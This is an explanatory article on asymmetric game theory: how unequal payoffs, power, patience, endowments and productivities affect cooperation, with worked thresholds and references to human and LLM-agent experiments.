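# Asymmetric Games Between AI Agents: How One Player's Advantage Affects Cooperation

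## Ways in which one player can be favoured

In game theory, a game is a situation in which each player's result depends on the other players' choices as well as its own. Each player tries to maximise a number called its payoff. *Time-Dependent Strategies in Repeated Asymmetric Public Goods Games* defines a symmetric game as one in which the players are interchangeable, both in their possible actions and in their possible payoffs. In an asymmetric game, swapping the players' positions changes what they can do, know or earn. The favoured player is the one in the better position, and it has that advantage before anyone moves.

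An LLM agent is a large language model with a role, a goal and a set of possible actions. Two such agents can be unequal because people who leave their bargaining to a model do not all use the same one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long classified market among the company's employees, some people's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, and others' ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents that run on the same model can also have unequal roles. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) put four copies of one model in charge of a shared resource and made one of them a boss or a king.

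### A Prisoner's Dilemma, equal and unequal

The police question two suspects separately. Each can keep quiet, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or testify, which counts as defecting. Each serves one year if both keep quiet and two years if both testify. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If each year served counts as a payoff of −1, the temptation T to defect against a cooperator is 0, the reward R for mutual cooperation is −1, the punishment P for mutual defection is −2, and the "sucker's payoff" S for cooperating with a defector is −3.

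Each suspect serves one year less by testifying, whatever the other does, so both testify. Neither can then do better by changing only their own choice, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium. Both serve two years, though they would have served one if both had stayed silent. A game in which each player gains by defecting, but all are better off if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) makes the game unequal by giving the second suspect a prior conviction, which adds five years to any sentence.

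| Outcome | Equal records (first, second) | Second has a conviction (first, second) |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep quiet | −1, −1 | −1, −6 |
| Only the first testifies | 0, −3 | 0, −8 |
| Only the second testifies | −3, 0 | −3, −5 |
| Both testify | −2, −2 | −2, −7 |

The second suspect is worse off in every row, but testifying still saves exactly one year, so a player who cares only about its own sentence should play both versions the same way. The inequality matters when comparing the two players. The second suspect's best possible result (five years) is worse than the first suspect's worst (three), so anyone who took a low payoff as a sign of good behaviour would mistake the second suspect for the cooperator even when only the second testifies. Demir and colleagues deal with this by rescaling each player's payoffs to run from 0 at S to 1 at T, which gives the two suspects identical numbers.

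Their formal definition gives each payoff a subscript for the player who receives it. A two-player game is a social dilemma if the following hold for player 1, and likewise for player 2:

- R₁ > P₁: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R₁ > S₁: mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator.
- 2R₁ > T₁ + S₁: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T₁ > R₁ ("greed"), or P₁ > S₁ ("fear"), or both.

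The dilemma is asymmetric if at least one of the four payoffs differs between the players: R₁ ≠ R₂, T₁ ≠ T₂, S₁ ≠ S₂ or P₁ ≠ P₂. For games with many steps, Demir and colleagues apply the same test to the long-run returns from cooperative and defecting policies, and the game is asymmetric if those returns differ between the players in at least one state. This definition of a dilemma is a little wider than the everyday one, because it includes games with only greed or only fear, where defection gives a higher payoff against only some of the other player's choices.

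An asymmetric game may not have a single favoured player. Demir and colleagues plot four unequal Prisoner's Dilemmas from earlier literature. In two of them, the same player does at least as well as the other in every outcome. In the other two, which player is favoured depends on the outcome. For instance, one player earns more than its partner would when facing a defector, but less when facing a cooperator.

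### The other games

The snowdrift game, also known as chicken or hawk-dove, has greed without fear. *Asymmetric Evolutionary Games* (McAvoy and Hauert, 2015) describes a version in which a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Clearing it brings each driver a benefit b and takes labour c, which they split if both shovel. If, for example, b = 4 and c = 2, two shovellers get 3 each, a lone shoveller gets 2 while the idle driver gets 4, and both get 0 if nobody shovels. The best reply to a defector is therefore to cooperate, but each driver would rather the other did the shovelling. The game becomes asymmetric if, say, one driver has to shovel uphill.

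A public goods game replaces the yes-or-no choice with an amount. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, give each of two players an endowment e every round, of which the player contributes some part g. A productivity factor p multiplies the contribution, and the players share the result evenly:

payoff of player 1 = e₁ − g₁ + (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂)/2

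When each player starts with 24 coins and p = 1.6, every contributed coin returns 0.8 coins to each player. The selfish choice is therefore to contribute nothing. If both players do this, they each end with 24 coins, but if both contribute everything, they each end with 38.4. Wang and colleagues also use a threshold version that pays each player a fixed reward once contributions reach a target. In this version, the difficulty is agreeing on how much each player should contribute.

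In a common-pool resource game, players take from a shared pool instead of contributing to one. Borah's version has four agents and a pool that starts at $120. Each round, every agent withdraws a multiple of $3, normally up to $30, and whatever remains doubles, to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses permanently. An agent's payoff for the round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what all four left behind. Taking another $3 therefore raises the taker's payoff by 0.25 (a gain of 1 minus a loss of 0.75) and lowers each other agent's payoff by 0.75. It also leaves less money in the pool to double.

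The last two games involve bargaining. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of, say, $10, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. Bargaining over a price leaves more room for talk. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), one LLM agent plays the buyer and another the seller of a real consumer product. Suppose the seller will accept anything above $40 and the buyer will pay up to $70. A sale then creates a surplus of $30, and the price determines how the two split it. At $65, the seller gains $25 and the buyer gains $5.

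### Kinds of advantage

Most advantages are structural, meaning that they lie in the rules. The suspect with the clean record has higher payoffs. In the public goods game, one player may have a larger endowment, such as the 36 coins against 12 that Wang and colleagues use, or a higher productivity. The players split the proceeds evenly, so a productive player's coin earns the partner as much as the giver. The productive player still has an advantage because contributing costs less when more of each coin comes back.

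One player can also have more moves available than the others, an advantage that is easier to recognise as power. Borah's king may take everything the other three players have left in the pool, with no $30 limit. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one person played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against two others and could replace one of them with a substitute after every ten rounds. The replaced player then sat out the next ten rounds without pay.

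Whether it is better to move first or last depends on the game. Borah's boss has the same $30 limit as the workers but has the advantage of moving last, after seeing what they took. In the snowdrift game it is better to commit first, because a driver who visibly stays in the car leaves the other to choose between payoffs of 2 and 0. The proposer in the ultimatum game has a similar advantage. A player can also be favoured by having more information. In one variant of Borah's game, only the king sees the true size of the pool, and the king announces a figure to the others before they choose. A king who understates it may lead them to take less and leave more.

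A player has an advantage in bargaining if it has a better outside option, which is what it gets without an agreement. *Chimpanzees’ understanding of social leverage* gives the example of a buyer who can push the price down because the next stall sells the same product for less. Patience is also an advantage. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed two players who take turns proposing how to divide a pie, each losing a fixed amount for every period of delay. If player 1 loses less per period, the only equilibrium that survives at every stage of the bargaining gives player 1 the whole pie, however small the difference.

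A more capable player can have an advantage even when the rules treat both players equally. In Project Deal, Opus and Haiku agents worked in the same market with the same possible moves, but the same broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

Experimental designs tend to give one player several of these advantages at once. Borah's king moves last and also has the wider choice. In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, the player who could dismiss partners also played twice as many games per round as anyone else. That experiment included a treatment without dismissals for comparison. Without such a control, it is hard to tell which advantage caused the result.

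### More leverage, less to gain

Some advantages conflict, as the donation game shows. In this simplified Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can incur a cost c to give the other a benefit b. McAvoy and Hauert let both numbers vary by player, so mutual cooperation earns player 1 the amount b₂ − c₁. The benefit player 1 can give or withhold, b₁, is its leverage over player 2, but it doesn't affect this payoff, which depends partly on player 2's leverage, b₂.

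In *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas*, Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues (2025) define power as the capacity to provide larger or smaller benefits. Their high-power player gives (1 + α)b and receives (1 − α)b, where α measures the inequality, and cooperation has the same cost c for both players. With b = 3, c = 1 and α = 0.5, the high-power player gives 4.5 and receives 1.5. Under mutual cooperation, it nets 0.5 and the low-power player nets 3.5. Their combined payoff is 4 for any α. With these values of b and c, the high-power player does better under mutual defection than mutual cooperation once α exceeds 2/3, so the game is no longer a social dilemma.

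Whether such a player is favoured is debatable. It can hurt its partner badly by walking away, but it earns less when things go well. This trade-off is partly a modelling choice, because a single number, α, both raises what the player gives and lowers what it gets. Modelling a patron who gives more and also gets more would require a different game.

*Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) separates control over the other player's payoff from control over one's own. In its equal game, a player who cooperates raises the other's average payoff by 40 points and lowers its own by 20. Two other games each introduce one kind of inequality. In the first, the weaker player's cooperation raises the stronger player's payoff by only 20. In the second, the stronger player's cooperation lowers its own payoff by 40. The effects are additive, so a player's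 gain from moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is the points it receives from its partner's cooperation minus the points it loses by cooperating. That gain is 20 in the equal game (40 − 20), but zero for the stronger player in both unequal games (20 − 20 and 40 − 40). A stronger player who defects in these games may be greedy, but mutual cooperation would also have given it no more than mutual defection.

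### Cooperation, total payoff and division

"Cooperation went up" can mean that players cooperated more often, that they earned more in total, or that they shared the proceeds more evenly. These outcomes don't always occur together. When Wang and colleagues ran the linear version of their game with people, contributions were about 70% of endowments in three treatments: full equality, unequal productivity alone, and "aligned" inequality, in which the more productive player also has the larger endowment. The aligned treatment produced the largest surplus because the player whose coins multiplied most held more of the money. Inequality also fell over the course of that treatment.

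In the experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, by contrast, the favoured player received nearly all of the gain from being able to dismiss partners. Cooperation rose over time only when that player had this power. The favoured player earned 24.3 cents per interaction with it and 20.7 without it, while the partners' earnings did not differ significantly (19.4 and 18.8 cents). In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues report a similar result for LLM agents in negotiation games. Greater capability raised both joint efficiency and the surplus that stronger agents extracted from weaker ones.

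A high cooperation rate can go with a lower total payoff. The rewards and punishments that induce people to cooperate have a cost, and *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) shows in a mathematical model that this cost can outweigh the benefit. A high score on Borah's "efficiency" can also go with a lower total payoff, because the measure compares the amount withdrawn with the most the pool can sustain. Four agents who take $15 each in all twelve rounds score a perfect 1 and earn 960 between them, but they would earn 1,440 and score 0 if they withdrew nothing.

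Dividing the payoffs also requires deciding what counts as fair. In an unequal donation game, *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) distinguishes equal payoffs from a "fair" division, which keeps the players' payoffs in the same proportion as under mutual cooperation. With the numbers above, that proportion is 0.5 to 3.5. The best way to equalize payoffs is for the high-power player to defect in about 55% of rounds while the low-power player always cooperates. Each then averages about 1.05, and the total falls from 4 to roughly 2.1. The high-power player is exploiting its partner if the baseline is the proportional division, but not if it is equal payoffs.

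## When repeated play sustains cooperation between unequal players

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cares only about its own payoff defects, whether or not the players are equal. Repetition changes this, because each player can make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now. The threat to stop cooperating may deter one player from defecting but not the other.

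### The retaliation threshold

Suppose that after each round, the players play another with probability δ, called the continuation probability. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is two if δ = 0.5 and five if δ = 0.8. Suppose also that both players use grim trigger, a strategy in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever.

A player who always cooperates gets R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

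R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The numerator is what the player gains by defecting once. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the amount the player then loses in every later round. A larger gain from defecting raises the threshold, and a larger loss in later rounds lowers it.

In an asymmetric game, each player has its own threshold for the discount factor δ, calculated from its own payoffs. Cooperation can last only if δ is at least as high as the larger threshold, because a player has no reason to cooperate with a partner who is about to defect. If the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.7, δ must be at least 0.7, and lowering the first player's threshold would not help.

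Some inequalities leave the threshold unchanged. The suspect with the clean record has T = 0, R = −1 and P = −2, which gives a threshold of 1/2. The suspect with the conviction has −5, −6 and −7, which also gives 1/2, because the five extra years cancel out. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number also leaves the threshold unchanged. But an advantage that reduces a player's loss when cooperation breaks down raises that player's threshold. If the first suspect served only a year and a half when both testified, P would be −1.5 and the threshold would rise to 2/3.

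The threat is credible because mutual defection is already a Nash equilibrium of the single round. Once cooperation has ended, neither player gains by being the only one to resume it. This makes grim trigger a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by departing from its strategy after any history of play. The Prisoner's Dilemma allows no harsher punishment, since a player can always secure at least P by defecting. So below the threshold, no strategy can keep both players cooperating in every round.

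Cooperation is also easier to sustain when nobody knows which round will be the last. In a known final round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both players defect. They then have nothing to protect in the round before it, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, show that cooperation can still survive through most of a long game with a fixed end if there is a small chance that a player is of an "irrational" type that carries out unprofitable threats.

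### Many possible divisions

The retaliation threshold applies only to the outcome in which both players cooperate in every round. The folk theorem covers the other outcomes. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff that the other players can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this is P. According to the theorem, if players are patient enough, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than its minimax payoff can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that for two players this holds even if every threat must be credible. For three or more players, they needed an extra condition to ensure that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

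Many of these equilibria give the players unequal payoffs even when the game is symmetric. In a donation game, for example, each player can pay 1 to give the other 3. If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects in every second round, player 1 averages 2.5 and player 2 averages 0.5. Both do better than the zero they would get from mutual defection, so player 2 will accept the arrangement if patient enough. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will reach, which *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game* (2019) calls a weak point. This is a large gap for unequal players, since a high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine how they divide the gains.

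### Players who value the future differently

The number δ can also measure patience. A player who values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now faces the same calculation as above. Two players may then have different values of δ, and each must compare its own value with its own threshold. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, study the extreme case, in which some players ignore the future and always choose the best reply for the current round. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that reply is to defect, so cooperation can't be sustained however patient the partner is.

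Unequal patience also lets two players gain by trading payoffs across time, as Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) show in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*. The impatient player takes more at the start and the patient one takes more later. Both players can be better off, by their own valuations, than under any fixed division.

Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023), in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, tested this with people. Two participants earned nothing unless they agreed on one of two outcomes, each of which paid 6 points to a different participant and 1 to the other. In one treatment, one participant had a 90% chance of remaining in the game after each round and the other had a 30% chance. The first three rounds therefore carry 70%, 21% and 6.3% of the total weight for the impatient (30%) player, and 10%, 9% and 8.1% for the patient (90%) player. This makes the 6 points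 worth more to the impatient player in the first two rounds and more to the patient player from the third round on. Most pairs roughly followed this pattern, giving the impatient player the high payoff for the first two or three rounds. Even a small difference (40% against 30%) reduced failures to agree compared with a treatment in which both had 30%, apparently because it gave the pair a way to decide who would get the high payoff first.

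These participants could talk before each game, and either outcome they might agree on was already an equilibrium of the single round. A trade is harder to sustain when someone would gain by breaking it. The player who benefits first must still want to continue after the rounds that favor it are over. Lehrer and Pauzner prove that many mutually beneficial trades are not equilibria, however patient the players are.

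### Unequal power in the donation game

Colnaghi and colleagues apply the threshold to their unequal donation game. The high-power player, who gives (1 + α)b at a cost of c but receives only (1 − α)b, has T = (1 − α)b, R = (1 − α)b − c and P = 0. Putting these into the formula gives

δ > c/((1 − α)b)

The low-power player's threshold is c/((1 + α)b), which is lower whenever α is above zero. Only the high-power player's condition matters. With b = 1 and c = 0.4, the thresholds are:

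| Power asymmetry α | High-power player | Low-power player |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

At α = 0.5, the high-power player gains a net 0.1 per round from mutual cooperation. If it instead takes its partner's gift once and gives nothing back, it gains 0.5. Cooperation must last an expected five rounds to match that, so the threshold for δ is 0.8. When α is 0.6 or higher, the gift is worth no more than what the player gives up to reciprocate, so cooperation is impossible at any δ below 1.

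The high-power player's leverage deters only its partner from defecting. Its own cooperation depends on the low-power player's leverage, which shrinks as α grows. The powerful player's defection can therefore be explained by how little it has to lose, without assuming that it wants to dominate.

This result depends on both players having the same cost of cooperation. In the more general game of McAvoy and Hauert, the same calculation gives player 1 a threshold of c₁/b₂, its own cost divided by its partner's leverage. If the high-power player at α = 0.5 could cooperate at half the usual cost, its threshold would fall from 0.8 back to 0.4, making it a much better partner.

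Colnaghi and colleagues derive their threshold differently. They model a population of high-power and low-power individuals who either play tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) or always defect. Strategies that earn more become more common. A lone defector facing tit-for-tat gets T once and P afterwards, just as it would against grim trigger, so universal cooperation is stable under the same condition. Universal defection is also stable, at every value of α and δ, so a population that passes the threshold may still never reach universal cooperation.

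Their equations also show that high-power individuals need more of their partners to reciprocate than low-power individuals do before tit-for-tat earns more than defection. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, comfortably above the threshold, a high-power individual needs more than 44% of its low-power partners to reciprocate, while a low-power individual needs only about 4% of its high-power partners to do so.

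### Acting according to one's power

A person can be the stronger party in one interaction and the weaker party in another, so Colnaghi and colleagues also let power vary between interactions. Half of all interactions are between equals. In the other half, an individual is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker party. A strategy now specifies whether to play tit-for-tat or always defect, separately for equal, stronger and weaker partners. This makes eight strategies, two of which make the same choice regardless of power.

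In the Prisoner's Dilemma, basing a strategy on power rarely helps. Two of the six power-dependent strategies are stable once everyone in an infinitely large population uses them, but they almost never win in finite populations. One of the two, which cooperates only with equals, does best within a narrow range of δ in populations of 500 or more. Otherwise, the winning strategy is to defect in every situation when δ is low and to reciprocate in every situation when δ is high.

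In the snowdrift game, one power-dependent strategy reciprocates with equals and stronger partners but defects against weaker ones. It beats both power-independent strategies when the continuation probability, δ, is low, but reciprocating with everyone overtakes it as δ rises.

The difference comes from what a cooperator gets when its partner defects. In this version of the snowdrift game, a player who does the whole job loses 2c, and two players who share it lose c each. With b = 1, c = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a weaker player who does all the work gains 1.5 and loses 0.8, for a net payoff of 0.7. Its stronger partner gets 0.5 without working. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same numbers, the weaker player would lose 0.4 and gain nothing.

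When two players using the power-dependent strategy have unequal power, the stronger one defects and the weaker one follows tit-for-tat, so only the weaker one cooperates in the first round. This outcome is poor in the Prisoner's Dilemma but good in the snowdrift game, where the work gets done without duplicated effort. Both players benefit over time because each will sometimes be the stronger one. Within any one relationship, however, the weaker player stops cooperating after the first round. This is a reason to expect the strategy to do less well when relationships are long and steady cooperation offers more.

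Power therefore helps players in the snowdrift game decide who does the work, but it doesn't increase reciprocal cooperation. In both games, the average frequency of cooperation falls as α rises, and falls further when δ is high.

### Unequal endowments and productivities

*Social dilemmas among unequals* (Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues, 2019) models a public goods game in which players can differ in both endowment (e) and productivity (r). A model with only one kind of inequality can make inequality look harmful in general.

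Consider player 1 in a two-player game where both contribute everything. If it withholds its endowment for a round, it keeps e₁ but loses its half-share of what that money would have produced, r₁e₁/2. Its immediate gain is (1 − r₁/2)e₁. Under grim trigger its partner then stops contributing, which costs player 1 r₂e₂/2 in every later round. The gain is T − R and the later loss is T − P, so

δ ≥ (2 − r₁)e₁/(r₂e₂)

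Player 2's condition is the same with the subscripts swapped. With n players, Hauser and colleagues require that for every player i with a positive endowment, δ times the sum of the others' rⱼeⱼ, divided by n, is at least (1 − rᵢ/n)eᵢ. They also prove that if grim trigger cannot sustain full contributions in such a game, no other strategy can.

Their five two-player cases divide 100 coins per round in different ways:

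| Endowments | Productivities | Player 1's threshold | Player 2's threshold | δ needed | Payoff to each if both contribute everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 80 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 80 |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 80 |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 87.5 |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.03 | 1.11 | impossible | 72.5 |

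When only endowments differ, the richer player has the weaker incentive to cooperate, because cooperation raises its payoff from 75 to 80 while raising the poorer player's from 25 to 80. When only productivities differ, the less productive player has the weaker incentive, because it gives up more for each coin it contributes. Giving the more productive player the larger endowment helps with both problems. The less productive player then has less to withhold, and it has more to lose if its partner stops contributing. The threshold for cooperation falls to 0.23, slightly below the threshold under full equality.

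In the last case, the less productive player has most of the money. If both players contributed everything, it would earn 72.5, which is less than the 75 it already has, so this is strictly no longer a social dilemma.

The division most favourable to cooperation is the one that needs the lowest δ. Multiplying the two players' thresholds makes the endowments cancel, which leaves (2 − r₁)(2 − r₂)/(r₁r₂). Moving money from one player to the other can therefore lower one threshold only by raising the other, and the higher of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

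e₁/e₂ = √[r₂(2 − r₂)/(r₁(2 − r₁))]

With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the best split gives the more productive player about 2.19 times as many coins as the other player, or about 69 of the 100. This lowers the δ required for cooperation to 0.17. When productivities are equal, an equal split is best.

Larger groups follow the same pattern. If one player's share of the total endowment is too large, full cooperation is impossible. If all contributions count equally and payoffs are linear, equal endowments allow full cooperation whenever any division does. Otherwise, full cooperation may require unequal endowments. In a three-player example with productivities of 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1, full cooperation with equal endowments requires δ of at least about 0.43. At δ = 0.3, the group can cooperate fully only if endowments are unequal.

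To study whether players would reach such an equilibrium, Hauser and colleagues simulated players who started with random strategies, repeatedly compared their current strategy with a random alternative, and usually switched if the alternative gave a higher payoff. The players sometimes made mistakes, and under grim trigger a single mistake ends cooperation permanently. Cooperation instead depended on "win-stay, lose-shift", which here means contributing everything if both players contributed the same fraction of their endowments in the previous round, and nothing otherwise. After a defection, two players with this strategy contribute nothing for one round and then return to contributing everything.

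A punishment this brief deters less. A defector gets T, then P, then R again, so defection is unprofitable only if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P). For the five cases in order, the minimum δ is 0.33, 3, 0.58, 0.30 and no solution. Endowment inequality alone now makes cooperation impossible, although grim trigger could sustain it at δ = 0.75. This matches the simulations, which produced substantial cooperation under full equality, unequal productivity and aligned inequality, but not in the other two cases. The ranking of the five cases stayed the same when the researchers varied the length of the game, the error rate and the strength of selection. Their experiment with people also produced the largest surplus under aligned inequality.

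### Resilience against efficiency

*Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a group can choose how to divide endowments, helping cooperation survive bad conditions usually conflicts with maximizing the total payoff. The most resilient division sustains full cooperation at the lowest δ, and for two players it is given by the square-root formula above. The most efficient division produces the largest total payoff among those that sustain full cooperation at a given δ.

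The efficient division is easy to derive for two players. Every coin moved to the more productive player raises the total, so the group should keep moving coins until that player is only just willing to contribute. If player 1 is the more productive, this happens when (2 − r₁)e₁ = δr₂e₂, and player 1's share of the money is then

δr₂/(2 − r₁ + δr₂)

With productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and δ = 0.5, the efficient division gives player 1 about 87 of the 100 coins. Full cooperation then turns the 100 coins into 182, compared with 171 under the most resilient division and 160 under an equal one. But player 1 stops contributing under the efficient division if δ falls below 0.5, whereas the most resilient division sustains cooperation down to 0.17.

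Hübner and colleagues prove that whenever the two divisions differ, the efficient one is more unequal than the resilient one by any measure of inequality. The efficient division can leave the least productive players with no endowment, which the resilient division never does. Although the players control different amounts of money, they split the proceeds equally, so they all earn the same under full cooperation.

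The best division of money for resilience also depends on the size of the group. It becomes more equal as the group grows relative to its members' productivities, and approaches perfect equality in very large groups. In one example with three players, whose productivities are about 3.0, 2.7 and 2.5, the best division gives almost all the money to the first. Doubling the group, with two players at each level, makes the best division nearly equal and raises the required δ from 0.005 to 0.238.

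In simulations of learning with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, total payoffs peaked when the more productive player had 79% of the money, which is between the resilient share of 69% and the most efficient share. Frequent mistakes or weak selection tended to favour divisions closer to the resilient one. The theory therefore supports giving the more productive player more of the money, but how much more depends on how reliably the players carry out their strategies.

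### Relaxing the assumptions

The thresholds above are calculated from known payoffs. A group that gives 75 coins to the player it believes to be more productive expects to need a δ of only 0.23. If both players actually have a productivity of 1.6, it needs 0.75, and if it has ranked them in the wrong order, full cooperation is impossible. Hauser and colleagues warn more generally that the right amount of inequality is hard to find when productivities are uncertain, and that too much is always harmful. Uncertainty about δ is less serious because grim trigger works at every value above the threshold, so players need only know that they are above it. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) constructs equilibrium strategies for a wider class of games without using the players' exact discount factors.

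Side payments can change the result much more. In the model of Colnaghi and colleagues, the joint gain from cooperation stays at 2(b − c) however unequal the players are. At α = 0.6, with b = 1 and c = 0.4, the low-power player gets all of this gain (1.2 per round), and cooperation fails because the high-power player gets none. Suppose the low-power player adds a payment of 0.4 to its gift each round. The high-power player now gives 0.4 and receives 0.8, so its threshold falls from 1 to 0.5. The low-power player gives 0.8 and receives 1.6, so its threshold rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Cooperation was impossible without the payment, but with it the game needs an expected length of only two rounds. *Infinitely repeated games with public monitoring and monetary transfers* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2012) shows that when players can pay each other, a simple class of equilibria with the same pattern of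 play over time can produce every payoff that more complicated public equilibria can. This holds even if players observe each other's actions imperfectly.

Firms that fix prices can compensate each other by dividing the market. Suppose two firms sell the same product. Either could take the whole market once by undercutting the other, but a price war would then leave both with no profit. A firm with a share s of the market will keep to the agreement if its δ is at least 1 − s. A firm with δ = 0.3 needs 70% of the market and a firm with δ = 0.8 needs only 20%, so there is enough for both. Adding the two conditions shows that an agreement is possible if the firms' average δ is at least 1/2. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* finds that in this type of market the average alone determines whether collusion is possible. The least patient player can block cooperation only if nobody can offer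 it a better deal. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derives a path on which the less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually give it up to the more patient ones, much as Agranov's participants took turns.

The basic model also assumes that players can't leave. If a player can defect and then leave for an outside option worth X per round, X replaces P in its threshold whenever X is higher than P. The high-power player at α = 0.5 earns 0.1 per round from cooperation, so an outside option of 0.05 raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.89, and one of 0.1 makes cooperation impossible. Exit can also strengthen cooperation if a partner's departure would leave a player with less than P. Losing the partner is then a harsher punishment than mutual defection, which lowers that player's threshold.

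Colnaghi and colleagues compare only tit-for-tat and constant defection, but no other strategy could sustain constant cooperation below their threshold, because none can push a defector's payoff below P. A wider choice of strategies matters more for how cooperation starts and survives mistakes, as the success of win-stay, lose-shift shows.

Grim trigger also fails if a strategy's complexity has a cost. *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs* (2026) represents a strategy as a machine with several internal states and charges the player λ for each one. When both players cooperate, grim trigger never uses its punishment state, so a player saves money by deleting it, and the threat disappears. The remedy is to use the punishment at the start. Both players defect for N rounds, as a kind of password, and then cooperate, and any departure sends them back to the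 beginning. This can sustain cooperation as long as λ is no higher than the largest value, over all whole numbers N, of

(N(R − P) − (T − R))/(N(N + 1))

For the two suspects, with R − P = T − R = 1, the largest value is 1/6, at N = 2 or N = 3. The gain from defecting once (T − R) and the loss from each round of punishment (R − P) matter here, as they do in the retaliation threshold.

All these models are also restricted to players who move simultaneously. *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (2025) finds that cooperation is harder to sustain when players take turns, although stable reciprocity is possible if their actions also change their environment.

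The rule that the higher threshold decides applies when players each choose for their own position, but it may not hold when strategies spread between positions. McAvoy and Hauert model a large network in which each player has k neighbours, costs and benefits depend on location, and payoffs only weakly affect which strategies spread. Under one common rule for how strategies spread, neighbours compete to fill the place of a player who dies. Cooperation is then expected to increase if the average benefit divided by the average cost exceeds k. A badly placed cooperator doesn't stop cooperation from spreading, because the strategy's success depends on its results across all locations.

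Equilibrium analysis also assumes that both players pursue their own interests. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* examines how far one player can control the relationship between the two payoffs, whatever the other does. A player gains no extra control by remembering more than the last round, provided it tracks its own previous probabilities of cooperating as well as the other's last move. In the unequal donation game, one player can sometimes force the payoffs to be equal but cannot force them to stay in the same proportion as under mutual cooperation, so a division that is fair in that second sense requires both players' consent.

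## Leadership, bargaining power and extortion

When δ is high, unequal players can sustain many different divisions of the gains from cooperation. An advantage often determines which division they reach, but it doesn't always benefit the player who has it.

### Conventions that prevent fights

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) used the hawk-dove game to study how animals compete for something they can't share, such as a territory. Each of two animals chooses to escalate or display. An animal that escalates fights until one of them retreats or is injured, while an animal that displays retreats if the other escalates. Winning adds V to an animal's payoff, and an injury subtracts D. If both escalate, each is equally likely to win and has an expected payoff of (V − D)/2. If both display, each has an expected payoff of V/2. If only one escalates, it gets V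 and the other gets 0.

Suppose V = 4 and D = 8. If nothing distinguishes the two animals, the stable behaviour is to escalate with probability V/D, which is one half. A quarter of contests then become fights, and each animal averages a payoff of 1.

Now suppose one animal owns the territory, the other is an intruder, and both know this. The rule "escalate if owner, retreat if intruder" is an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once a whole population follows it, no rare alternative does better. An intruder that fought would average −2 instead of 0, and an owner that only displayed would average 2 instead of 4. Fights stop, and an animal that is the owner half the time averages 2. The rule is stable even if owners fight no better than intruders and value the territory no more. The reverse rule, where owners retreat and intruders escalate, is equally stable.

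Selten (1988) generalised the result in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts*. If opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy can't involve randomising, so the mixture that produced the fights can't last. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* links these conventions to correlated equilibria, with the roles as signals. In a correlated equilibrium, players act on signals, as drivers do at a traffic light, and no player gains by ignoring its own.

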